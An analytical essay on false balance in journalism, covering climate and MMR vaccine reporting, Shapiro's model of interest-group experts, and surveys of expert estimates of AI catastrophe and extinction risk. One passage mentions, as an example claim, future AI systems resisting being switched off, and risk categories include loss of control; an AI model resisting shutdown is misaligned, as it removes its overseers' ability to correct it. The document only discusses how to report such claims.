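The journalist John Fleck objected on his blog, Inkstain, that this confuses science with policy. He argued that the IPCC describes what is happening and what to expect under different levels of emissions, and leaves politicians to decide what to do and when. In his view, a reporter who quotes people for and against immediate cuts in emissions is explaining a political debate. Fleck is right about this, so the 78.2% figure is weak evidence of false balance. His argument doesn't apply to the 52.7% figure, which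 concerns a question of fact, and he accepted that false balance might have marred some stories about the science.

Fleck took a second objection from the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. Surveys had repeatedly shown that most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. If so, newspapers could hardly have kept the public from learning this, and efforts to persuade people that warming was real were "pretty much wasted on the convinced". A reader replied with a Fox News poll in which 59% of Americans thought human activity had contributed to climate change, a majority but well short of the agreement among scientists.

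However, people can accept that the planet is warming and still think scientists are divided about it, and a two-sided story would most directly encourage the second belief. In *Special Interests and the Media*, the economist Shapiro (2014) cites a 2004 poll on this question. Among people with an opinion, 52% said scientists were divided on the existence of global warming and its impact, and 45% said the great majority agreed it existed and could do significant damage. So Pielke may have been right about what Americans believed about the climate, while about half of them were wrong about what scientists believed. The poll can't establish that newspapers caused this mistake, but experiments on readers can test that more directly.

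### Who supplied the other side

Some of the dissenters reached reporters through an organised effort. In 1998 someone leaked a plan, drawn up by a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute, to recruit and train five independent scientists to talk to the press. The planners intended to measure success partly by the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. They proposed spending $600,000 on media relations aimed at science writers, editors, columnists and television correspondents.

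The journalist Ross Gelbspan learned early on that the fossil fuel industry was paying some of these experts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The danger of fair and balanced* (2014). The sceptics' work had persuaded him to drop a book he was planning about climate change. Then a climate scientist told him that the sceptics were using data selectively, and wondered who funded them. The coal industry later flew four sceptics to an obscure hearing in Minnesota, where Gelbspan says he was the only journalist in the room. He suggested that the official in charge make them disclose their funding, and they named the fossil fuel industry under oath.

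The sceptics' credentials made them hard to dismiss. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, but his field was solid-state physics, so he was a clear case of epistemic trespassing. Fred Singer was an atmospheric physicist and the first director of the American weather satellite service, which gave him a much better claim to speak on climate. From 2000 to 2010, ten leading American newspapers cited the two of them 31% as often as they cited the most-quoted scientist on the other side.

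Even viewers who heard that most scientists agreed about climate change might not have known whether that was true. In a 1997 debate on CNN, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency asked John Sununu, a former White House chief of staff, how he could reject the views of 2,500 scientists. Sununu replied, "Because there are 2500 on the other side."

The sociologist Rachel Wetts looked for the same preference in how newspapers used press releases. She took a random sample of 1,768 releases about climate change, issued by businesses, government bodies and campaign groups over nearly three decades from 1985. She then used plagiarism-detection software to find which ones the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* had drawn on, according to Climate Social Science Network's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020). The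 newspapers cited about 14% of the releases that opposed action on climate change and 7% of those that supported it, as Courthouse News' *Opponents of Climate Action Get More News Coverage Than Supporters, Study Finds* reported. Releases from large businesses and business coalitions were cited relatively often, and those from scientific and technical organisations were cited least.

In Popular Science's *Major news outlets are handing the mic to big business on climate*, Wetts describes this as opponents getting twice as much airtime. But opponents issued only 10% of the releases. If all the other releases supported action, the newspapers cited about 25 from opponents and 111 from supporters. Opponents would account for about 18% of the cited releases, which is nearly double their share of the sample but far from half.

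Reporters looking for an opposing voice could produce this pattern without sympathising with the opponents. If nine releases in ten support one position and every story needs an opposing view, reporters will use the tenth release more often than any of the nine. Wetts's figures are consistent with that, but they have two weaknesses as evidence of false balance. Most of the disagreement was about what to do, which Fleck would call a fair subject for debate. The software also couldn't identify releases that reporters quoted to criticise them, as Maxwell Boykoff and another researcher pointed out to Popular Science. Wetts replied that readers tend to remember the claim and forget the context.

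Most of the business releases in her sample supported action, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that business opposed it, because the opponents got the attention.

### How far the habit faded

Two-sided coverage of the causes of warming became much rarer in newspapers after about 2005. In *Flogging a dead norm?*, Boykoff (2007) found that American newspapers still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but less so in 2005 and 2006. British newspapers showed no major divergence in any of the four years. American television had been worse than the newspapers. Another of Boykoff's studies found that 69% of its news broadcasts on human-caused climate change between 1995 and 2004 gave the competing views roughly equal attention.

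The largest later count is by McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* Other researchers, including Merkley in 2020, had repeated parts of the original work, but mostly in one Western country at a time. McAllister and colleagues randomly sampled 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 2,662 gave some view of what causes climate change. Two people coded each article independently, with good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81).

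About 90% of the 2,662 articles represented the science accurately. Another 150 (5.6%) gave human and natural causes of climate change equal weight, and 113 (4.2%) denied or played down the human contribution.

The drop from 53% to under 6% exaggerates the change somewhat. The later study includes countries where the habit may never have been as strong, and it leaves out the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It also counts letters and editorials, whose writers don't have to be balanced. And an article could count as accurate just by taking human-caused warming for granted, as in one of the study's examples, a report about a senator's plan for a bill to reduce emissions. But the *New York Times* is in both studies, and only 6.9% of its articles in the later one were balanced. Differences in method probably explain at most a small part of the fall.

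The remaining errors were concentrated in a few newspapers, as a selection of the results shows.

| Newspaper | Accurate | Balanced | Denied or played down human causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Toronto Star* (Canada) | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| *Guardian* and *Observer* (Britain) | 95.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| *Washington Post* (United States) | 93.7% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| *New York Times* (United States) | 91.2% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
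| *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* (Britain) | 72.5% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| *Daily* and *Sunday Telegraph* (Australia) | 71.2% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| *National Post* (Canada) | 70.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |

The three least accurate newspapers all lean to the right. At the *National Post* and the *Daily Mail*, articles that denied or played down the human contribution to climate change were more than twice as common as balanced ones. Those newspapers' main fault was taking the wrong side, which a rule against false balance would have done little to correct.

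Accuracy could also fall temporarily. It was lowest in 2010, at 81.8%, just after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and sceptics accused the scientists of withholding data. It was highest in 2015, at 96.3%.

Sceptics still appeared in the news after balance declined. In 2009 and 2010, 34% of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* included a sceptical voice. Other research that McAllister and colleagues cite found that reporters increasingly quoted sceptics while explaining why they were wrong. Counting how often sceptics appear would miss that change, so studies of false balance also have to record how articles treat them.

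Much of the argument about climate change moved from whether people were warming the planet to what to do about it. *From climate scepticism to discourses of delay in UK editorials* (Hayes, Gabbatiss and Butler, 2025) examined editorials in 17 British newspapers from 2011 to 2021. Outright denial declined, and even right-leaning newspapers became more supportive of action. But editorials continued to argue, for example, that other countries should go first or that particular policies would cost too much. Some of these claims can be checked, and some may be wrong. Many also involve judgments about cost and fairness that no survey of climate scientists could settle, so it is much harder to say what false balance would look like in reporting on them.

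### The MMR vaccine and autism

The vaccine case began in 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study in the *Lancet* of children with bowel and developmental disorders. At a press conference, Wakefield said that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism, and that he could "not support the continued use" of it. Later reviews of the evidence found no support for a link, and the *Lancet* eventually retracted the study.

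Shapiro reviews the main research on the coverage. Christopher Clarke's study of British and American newspapers found that nearly a third of British articles on the subject from 1998 to 2006 gave arguments both for and against a link. American newspapers also covered the claim, and thousands of American families sought compensation for harm they blamed on the vaccine, but Shapiro says the dissenters got particular attention in Britain.

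Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers, of Cardiff University, reported in 2003 that 53% of British adults thought there was equal evidence on both sides. Critics of false balance would expect this serious misunderstanding, but it was more common among the public than two-sided articles were in the press. Only about a third of the articles in Clarke's count argued both ways. People may have picked up the idea from television or from other parents. They may also have read an alarming story one week and a reassuring one the next, and concluded that the evidence was evenly split even though neither story was balanced. All these studies coded articles one at a time, so they couldn't detect balance across articles.

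The share of British children who received MMR fell significantly after 1998. Rates for other vaccines, which Wakefield hadn't criticised, showed no such fall. Parents therefore seem to have been reacting to the claim about MMR in particular. A general loss of trust in vaccination, or trouble getting to a doctor, would probably have lowered the other rates too.

Researchers can't tell from these figures how much of the effect came from two-sided reporting and how much came from the claim itself. Some parents would probably have refused the vaccine even if every newspaper had reported Wakefield's press conference once and then printed only rebuttals. Researchers would need to compare similar groups of parents who had read different kinds of coverage to measure what balance added. Measles cases in England and Wales reached their highest level in decades in 2012, which shows how much can depend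 on vaccination rates, but not how many of those cases resulted from the way newspapers chose and weighed their experts.

### How one opposing expert can hide a consensus

Shapiro built a mathematical model to explain how honest reporters could leave the public ignorant of what experts agree on. In the version from January 2014, experts on a yes-or-no question are either unanimous and right or evenly divided. Two interest groups want the public to believe opposite answers. A story then comes about in four steps:

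1. The reporter phones one expert, chosen at random.
2. The reporter asks the interest group on the other side for a comment.
3. If the group has an expert of its own, the reporter prints both opinions, and readers can't tell which of the two came from the group. If it has none, the reporter prints only the first opinion.
4. A reader, who knows only what is in the story, decides how likely each answer is and supports a policy to match.

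Each group decides beforehand whether to pay for an expert. It knows what the profession thinks, and the price depends on that. A group can easily find an expert who shares its view when the profession is divided, but if experts are united against it, the group has to make a non-expert look like an expert, perhaps by setting up an institute for that person to run.

This can work well. If moving a reader from certain opposition to certain support is worth 1 to a group, moving the reader only as far as complete uncertainty is worth 0.5. If an expert who will defy a united profession costs more than 0.5, and one from a divided profession costs little, the groups may supply experts only when the profession really is divided. Two-sided stories then appear only when they should, and the reporter learns the state of expert opinion from two phone calls. Shapiro thinks most factual questions are like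 this.

Quoting an expert from each side fails when much is at stake, because an expert then costs a group little compared with what it could gain. If both groups can always supply an expert, every story has two sides, and readers learn nothing from the fact that experts disagree.

Oddly, this is more likely on questions that experts usually agree about, because an unopposed expert is more convincing there and a group will spend more to have that expert contradicted. Shapiro uses γ (gamma) for the chance that a randomly chosen expert is right. In his model, experts are unanimous with probability 2γ − 1 and divided with probability 2(1 − γ). If γ is 0.95, they are unanimous 90% of the time, and a reader who sees one unopposed expert can be 95% confident in that expert's answer. Cutting that confidence to 50% is worth 0.45 to the losing group. If γ is 0.6, an unopposed expert makes the reader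 only 60% confident, and a reply is worth just 0.10. Suppose (these figures are invented) that nobody has yet paid for such experts and that one who will contradict a united profession costs 0.4. A group would pay when γ is 0.95 but not when it is 0.6.

Real professions usually have a few dissenters, so the group can find an expert without having to create one. Suppose, in an example that isn't Shapiro's, that each of 100 experts independently has a 3% chance of dissenting. The chance that at least one dissents is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If each had a 30% chance, at least one dissenter would be practically certain. In either case, a reporter who looks for someone on the other side will nearly always find one, and readers may see the same two-sided story whether dissent is rare or common.

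False balance arises when reporters seek out a dissenter. If they instead phoned two experts at random, the two would disagree about 6% of the time when dissent was at 3% (2 × 0.03 × 0.97) and 42% of the time when it was at 30% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Over many stories, readers could tell these cases apart. Experts don't form their opinions independently, since they read the same research and often trained together. That makes it more likely that a group of 100 has no dissenters, but many professions have thousands of members, which makes it less likely.

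In the October 2016 version, Shapiro dropped the random expert and assumed that the reporter already knows whether the evidence favours one side. Readers in this version worry that the reporter may be "captured", meaning committed to one side whatever the facts. Because a captured reporter never prints both sides, readers know that the writer of a two-sided story isn't captured, but they may suspect the writer of a one-sided story even when it is true. A reporter who wants readers to trust future stories therefore prints an opposing claim whenever one is available, and interest groups make sure to supply them. This may be why the *New York Times* routinely quoted tobacco industry representatives on smoking and cancer until 1979. Shapiro finds it hard to believe that its editors still thought the science was much in doubt.

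Readers may therefore learn more from a reporter whose politics they know. If a reporter known to vote Republican writes that people are warming the planet, few readers will suspect that an environmental group is behind the story. In this model, rules that oblige broadcasters to air every side protect the public from captured reporters when false claims are hard to produce, but spread false claims when they are easy to produce.

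Shapiro's data fit the model but don't prove it. Americans who read a newspaper every day were 18 percentage points more likely than others to know which party controlled the House of Representatives, and 15 points more likely to know who the British prime minister was. But they were only slightly more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Across 11 countries, the public was more inclined to accept human-caused warming where journalists said they always made clear which side in a dispute had the better position. That is a small sample, and the countries differ in many other ways. Shapiro calls the evidence "only suggestive" and says the model goes too far in predicting that the public will learn nothing, since Americans did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer.

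The model also has to allow for the decline of balance in newspapers after 2005, when the money at stake in climate policy certainly hadn't shrunk. The 2014 version can, because it has more than one stable outcome. When reporters don't call the other side, groups have no reason to pay for experts, and without those experts reporters gain nothing by calling. The press could therefore move from one stable outcome to another and stay there. Shapiro doesn't explain what would set off such a change.

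## When quoting both sides on AI is fair

Experts are divided on many questions about AI, whereas nearly all the relevant experts came to agree on climate change. When experts are divided, a reporter who presents one side as right misleads readers more than one who quotes both. This is the best argument for current practice.

Suppose that readers who see one expert on each side assume an even split, and that readers who see only one view assume experts are unanimous. If the real split is 60 to 40, a two-sided story leaves its readers wrong by 10 percentage points, and a story that quotes only the majority leaves them wrong by 40. If the split is 97 to 3, the errors are 47 points and 3 points. The errors are equal at 75 to 25. Real readers don't take quotations so literally, but the calculation suggests that two-sided reporting can be the better choice even when a substantial majority of experts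 agree. A reporter who can't follow the science may also mistakenly quote only the minority, which in the 60–40 case leaves readers wrong by 60 points.

Schipani, in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, tests the argument on a case where leaving out the dissenters might save lives. She imagines a reporter, Natalie, writing early in the COVID-19 pandemic about whether everyone should wear a mask. Most of the evidence suggests masks slow the spread, some suggests they make no difference, and a little suggests they could make things worse. Natalie fears that some readers who hear about the disagreement will trust none of the evidence and go unmasked. She could print only the leading view, but that would hide a real disagreement to steer people's behaviour. Schipani thinks many journalists would find that too close to manipulation, and readers who found out might stop trusting the press.

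Schipani concludes that Natalie should report the disagreement and explain why most of the evidence points one way. Schipani also wants reporters to ask scientists what evidence would change their minds, because a scientist who has no answer may not be responding to evidence. She accepts that some readers will lose confidence in the short run. Reporters who cover AI could face the same temptation as Natalie, whatever their own view of the risk. One who fears extinction may want to leave out the sceptics so that readers take the danger seriously, while one who thinks the fear is a distraction may want to leave out the people who are afraid.

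### Balance against reliability

Gerken, the philosopher who proposed the guideline for experts speaking outside their field, has also examined the two duties of science reporters that conflict here. One, which he calls Balanced Reporting, is to present opposing hypotheses without favouring any. The other, Reliable Reporting, is to present the most reliably supported hypotheses and avoid the rest. Each sounds reasonable, but a reporter can't follow both when one hypothesis has much better support than its rival.

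Gerken thinks both rules need changing, though some critics would settle the conflict by dropping balance from science reporting altogether. Balanced Reporting is too general because it applies even where the evidence is lopsided, and Reliable Reporting is too strict because it forbids any mention of a hypothesis that lacks reliable support. Scientists take many such hypotheses seriously, including new ideas they haven't tested yet and possible drug side effects that they check for even though nothing in the evidence suggests them. People outside the mainstream may also notice a problem before they can prove it. Applied strictly, Reliable Reporting could have kept early warnings about runaway AI and early complaints about biased software out of the news.

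Gerken's solution starts from three features of scientific justification. It is generally more reliable than other kinds, it comes in degrees, and scientists can usually put it into words. Reporters can therefore present opposing hypotheses while saying what kind of evidence each one has and how strong it is. Gerken revises both rules to require this, which removes the conflict. Neither revised rule obliges a reporter to include a weak view, so a story about the movement of continents needn't mention people who think the Earth is flat.

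In one of Gerken's examples, a CNN story about the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism quoted a medical expert who pointed to 17 earlier studies in seven countries, involving hundreds of thousands of children. Citing the studies gives readers evidence, whereas some readers told only how many scientists agree may take the agreement as a sign of the scientists' politics. Gerken concedes that reporters often lack the space or knowledge to explain the evidence, and that nobody has directly tested his revised rules.

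His approach leads to nearly equal treatment of the two sides on whether AI could cause extinction. The warning rests mainly on reasoning, and so do the usual reassurances, such as that very capable systems are far off or that people will be able to control them. Neither side has evidence comparable to 17 studies of hundreds of thousands of children. Readers learn more from a reporter who explains this than from one who only sets two confident quotations side by side.

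### What two quotations tell a reader

In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denied that it was. Read refused, and the station went ahead with another guest. In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, Terzian (2025) uses the broadcast to explain how a listener can reason sensibly and still reach a false conclusion.

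Listeners who aren't climate scientists can't assess the measurements, so they depend on what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good the direct evidence is or how well people have judged it. The BBC's broadcast gave them misleading higher-order evidence. Inviting Foster implied that he was credible, and staging a debate implied that the evidence was divided. A listener with little other information could reasonably decide to wait until scientists had settled the matter, although about 97% of them already agreed.

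Such an impression is hard to correct. Even if the other guest refutes Foster's arguments, Foster keeps the credibility that comes from a BBC invitation. If the presenter tells listeners that Foster isn't competent, they may wonder why he was invited and trust the BBC less on other subjects. Terzian blames the broadcaster more than the listener, because the BBC could have foreseen the mistake. She thinks it was reckless or negligent, but not that it meant to deceive anyone.

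The same reasoning can be sound. In another of Terzian's examples, someone finds an unsigned painting among their grandmother's belongings and shows it to two art historians. One says a famous artist painted it and the other disagrees. The owner has no reason to trust one more than the other, so it is sensible to suspend judgement. Suppose a newspaper reports a similar dispute but leaves out that one of the historians used a method that nearly all art historians reject. Readers would suspend judgement for the same reason as the owner, but the story would have misled them.

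Terzian's argument is about what listeners could reasonably infer, and she didn't test it on an audience. If she is right, though, one-sided stories must also give readers higher-order evidence. A story that quotes only people who expect AI to destroy humanity, or only people who dismiss the idea, implies that no credible expert disagrees.

### A claim and the people who can judge it

The two painting stories could be identical on the page. One is misleading because of how other art historians regard the method, which readers can't see. Counting the quotations in an article is therefore not enough to identify false balance. Balance is false only in relation to a particular claim and the experts competent to judge it. To check for it, a reporter has to state the claim, work out which field or fields could assess it, and find out how opinion in those fields divides.

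Many AI stories fail at the first step, because "AI is dangerous" is too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Even numerical estimates may not be comparable. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Irving may not disagree at all, and Williams's estimate assumes conditions that governments might prevent, so an article that presented the three as low, middle and high estimates could mislead readers.

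The second step can rule out a pair of experts who would suit another claim. For example, a safety researcher and a sceptical machine learning researcher may be a fair pair to quote on whether future systems will resist being switched off, but not on whether a model broke into a company's network last month.

Some claims do fall mostly within one field. Whether bigger versions of present systems will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, is mainly a question for machine learning researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought this unlikely or very unlikely. With that split, quoting one person from each side would mislead readers about as much as quoting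 only the majority, because the first suggests that researchers are evenly divided and the second that they all agree. The best course is to quote both sides and give the figure and the survey's date, because the survey is older than the current models and some members may have changed their minds.

### What 272 specialists thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came close to applying this test on a large scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions to the subject. They divided AI risk into 24 types and asked participants to rate the severity of only those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each type.

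The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years.

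If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

"Catastrophe" covered more than many readers of a headline about "a 10% chance of catastrophe" would assume. It meant, for example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The money threshold is easy to reach. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses reported to the FBI alone would come to about $105 billion over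 five years. AI is responsible for only part of that, but a participant who added up losses over the five years could have counted a steady run of fraud as a catastrophe.

The percentages are also averages, and an average doesn't show that the experts agree. If 80 people in a panel of 100 said 5% and the other 20 said 80%, the average would be 20%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their participants disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They also warn against combining the 18 risks. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18), but the risks are probably connected, and nobody asked the panel for a combined figure.

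The researchers also asked everyone to choose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24. The answers varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of participants, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If people had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Some of the variation comes from overlapping categories. For example, "disinformation and influence" and "loss of consensus reality" were separate options, and more than a fifth of the panel chose each.

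The rankings from the two exercises sometimes differed. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, since only people who knew about overreliance had rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. Elsewhere they raise the opposite possibility, that experts worry most about the risks they study. They also suggest that people were worried about things the severity scale didn't capture. The published rankings don't show which explanation is right. The data are public, so someone could check whether participants chose risks in their own fields more or less often than other people did. Until then, a reporter who asks a specialist in one AI risk which risk is the worst should treat the answer as partly an outsider's opinion.

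The panel doesn't represent all AI researchers. People who think AI risk is mostly nonsense are unlikely to spend two years working on it. The researchers invited 826 people from their own list or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other panel members seem to have nominated themselves or come through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

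### Surveys on extinction and mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, died within five years. The table gives the median answers, which depended heavily on how quickly AI improved.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
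| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. A reporter could truthfully write that experts put the risk this century at 2%, or at 10%, but either figure would mislead readers unless the reporter also named the scenario it assumes. Both figures cover events that nine tenths of humanity could survive, so neither is an estimate of extinction risk.

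These answers look far less alarming than those of Saeri's panel, who gave several risks around a 20% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because 800 million deaths is a much higher threshold than 1 million deaths or $100 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked a more comparable question, about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, compared with the 21.5% that Saeri's panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. So Saeri's panel seems gloomier, although it could also count harm to democracy or privacy, and multiplying two medians gives only a rough answer. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of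 predicting world events, put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 70%, and members of the public put it at 35%.

The best-known figure on extinction is now three years old. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). With a mean that high, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%, so "experts say 5%" hides wide disagreement. In their summary of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be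 better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

Critics object to the question as well as the answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions.

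AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the group that ran it, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Different wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence that a few committed worriers didn't produce the result, but it is also a reason not to rely on the number, because many respondents had barely considered the question. Field's survey gives a similar reason for caution, since most of its respondents knew at most the name of a central idea in AI safety.

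In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. They avoided probabilities, which they think hide researchers' uncertainty. They analysed the responses of 4,260 people, and only 3.4% of the written answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

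The low figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Because an answer could fall into up to three categories, these two and the original category together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. That is still a small minority, but the upper end would be close to the share for misinformation.

The two teams also dispute whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in their analysis are 4.3% of the 99,516 they invited. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, got answers from 15%. Either sample could be skewed, though the higher response rate limits the possible skew somewhat more.

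The results of the two surveys are compatible. Someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. A reporter who presented the surveys as two sides of an argument, with one showing that researchers fear extinction and the other that they don't, would create a dispute out of answers to different questions.

A public event at Harvard University on AI and extinction shows most clearly how much the choice of people matters. Before it began, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are probably worried already. It also mentions changes to the question and more than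 two years of AI progress.

The 2023 survey remains the standard comparison because nothing of similar size has replaced it. As recently as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used it as the human benchmark when putting the same question to 241 AI models. The models' answers are interesting but don't amount to a second panel of experts, since models learn largely from what people have written. AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as still to come.

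### Five claims

The evidence supports quoting people who disagree about extinction, but it doesn't support doing the same for every claim about AI. The first row of the table draws on the cryptographers' review of Anthropic's lattice results and on NIST's statement about those results. The last row is partly a matter of values, as is much of the argument over climate policy.

| Claim | Competent field | State of agreement | Fair treatment |
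| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new lattice attack breaks the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards | Cryptanalysis | The review panel found that it doesn't, and NIST remains confident in both | Say that it doesn't; quote a dissenter only with a specific technical reason |
| Scaling up present methods will produce AGI | Machine learning | 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely, before the current models | Quote both sides and give the majority and its date |
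| AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | AI risk research and forecasting | Median estimates of 62% and 70% | Say that both groups think it more likely than not, and explain the threshold |
| AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Machine learning, AI safety, cybersecurity and political science together | Wide disagreement; median of 5% and mean of 16.2% in 2023 | Quote several people from different fields, with the time limit and conditions of each estimate |
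| Governments should slow AI development | No single field; partly a question of values | Researchers disagree about whether slower progress would be better | Report it as a political debate, and separate factual claims from preferences |

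## Whether the choice of expert changes what audiences believe

Critics and defenders of how reporters now choose experts disagree most about the effect on readers. A badly chosen expert leaves readers with a false picture of the risk if they believe each expert they read, but does little harm if they already discount most of what they read. Experiments can show which view is right, because the researcher decides who reads what, but counts of quotations can't.

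Quoting an expert could change what readers think experts believe, what readers believe themselves, or how they act. One can change without the others. For example, a smoker can know that doctors agree smoking is harmful, only half believe them, and keep smoking.

### Two comments beside a full count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a complete count of the experts on each side, which news stories rarely supply. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and a table of how a panel of leading economists had judged it. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, while 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Only 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled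 workers to find jobs, while 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed.

About half the participants also read two short comments, which Koehler labelled as coming from one economist who agreed with the statement and one who disagreed. Given those labels, participants had no reason to think economists were evenly split.

Participants then judged how far the panel agreed, partly by estimating the chance that two members picked at random would share an opinion. Based on the table, that chance was about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage. Reading the comments made people see less agreement on the settled questions, but hardly changed how they saw the disputed ones. Those who had read the comments were also less likely to say that economists agreed enough on the settled questions to guide government policy.

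The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that the other factors left unexplained, and about 2% for the policy question. Koehler also asked people how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, which they could work out from the table. Reading the comments had no statistically significant effect on these answers, so the comments may distort people's general impressions more than their calculations.

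Koehler found much the same with films, in three experiments with about 740 people. Participants estimated the overall score out of 100 that a review website had given ten unnamed films, five that critics liked and five that divided them. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative, and some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. Those excerpts made people separate the good films from the mediocre ones less clearly, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. (Researchers call this measure d. At a d of 0.3, the average person in one group scores higher than about 62% of the other group.)

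The change on the 100-point scale was slight. In the first experiment, people who saw only the counts rated the good films about 35 points above the mediocre ones, compared with about 34 points for people who also read the excerpts. The gap shrank most, by nearly five points, in the third experiment, where participants had to score each excerpt first and so had to read it properly. Koehler thinks the effect might also be stronger in real news, because readers notice the two people arguing, while the count, if the reporter gives one, is in the background.

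He offers several explanations for why comments make people less clear about a count they can see. One is that people find it hard to allow for how someone chose an example. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard judged guards in general by him, even when they knew that he was unusually cruel and that the interviewer had picked him for it. Hearing from two speakers may also lead people to divide expert opinion into two categories, and people given two categories tend towards an even split. Or seeing a disagreement may make people less sure of everything connected with it.

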